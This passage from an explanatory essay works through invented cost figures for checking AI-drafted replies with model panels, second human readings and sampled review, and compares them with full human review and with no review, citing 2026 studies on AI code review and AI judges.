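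*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded. AI review also creates some work, since 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

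### Spending the saving on more checking

The hypothetical firm can spend some of the $333,000 it saves on checking on the human reviews most likely to find faults.

A second reading is especially cheap for some of the replies that the first reviewer releases. In the earlier breakdown, 2,860 replies have two or three flags and contain 1,560 faults. The first reviewer releases about 1,570 of them, including 312 faulty ones. Having a colleague read all the released replies in this group costs about $6,300. If the colleague catches only half of the faulty ones, because some faults are hard for anyone to see, the firm would still prevent $156,000 of damage.

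The firm can then add the 10,000 doubtful replies that all three models passed, which cost $40,000 to read and yield 80 more faults.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Spent on checking | Missed faults | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans read everything | $400,000 | 400 | $800,000 |
| Pipeline | $67,000 | 640 | $707,000 |
| Pipeline with second readings | $73,300 | 484 | $557,300 |
| Pipeline with second readings and doubtful replies | $113,300 | 404 | $517,300 |

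The last arrangement misses only slightly more faults than full human review, for less than a third of the checking budget. It also protects the firm against weaker reviewers. If reviewers caught only 60% of faults on first reading, and second readers still caught half of what the first missed, the full cost would be about $723,000, still below the $800,000 for full human review by reviewers who catch 80%.

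More checking can also mean covering more items. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that three people need about 35 hours in total to score 100 conversations with a voice agent, while two AI judges can do it for a few dollars. It presents the added coverage as a greater benefit than the savings, because the same staff could oversee 1,000 conversations a week. They would score two contentious criteria out of eight on every conversation and check a tenth of the remaining scores.

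That plan is feasible only if fewer people read each conversation. If each criterion takes equal time, using one rater per conversation would take about 38 hours a week, while using three would take about 114. The firm would lose some precision on each conversation but examine ten times as many.

### When nobody could afford full human review

Many organisations would not read everything even without AI review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For heavily automated contributors, which the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was below 30%. *On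 Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review.

If the invented firm could never have paid $400,000, it should compare the pipeline with releasing everything unread, including all 2,000 faults. The pipeline prevents 1,360 of those faults for $67,000, or about $49 each, so it is worth having if a missed fault costs more than that. If each missed fault costs $1,000, the pipeline leaves the firm $1,293,000 better off. If reviewers catch only 60%, the cost per prevented fault rises to about $66.

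The firm should also compare the pipeline with spending the same $67,000 on human checks alone. That would pay for 16,750 checks, and reviewers would find about 268 faults if the firm chose the replies at random. The panel helps the same reviewers find five times as many by directing them to replies that are more likely to be faulty.

Comparing the pipeline with no review is fair only if the firm would otherwise have sent the AI's drafts unread. If it would have kept people writing the replies, it should compare the 640 missed faults with the errors those people make, and the pipeline's cost with their wages.
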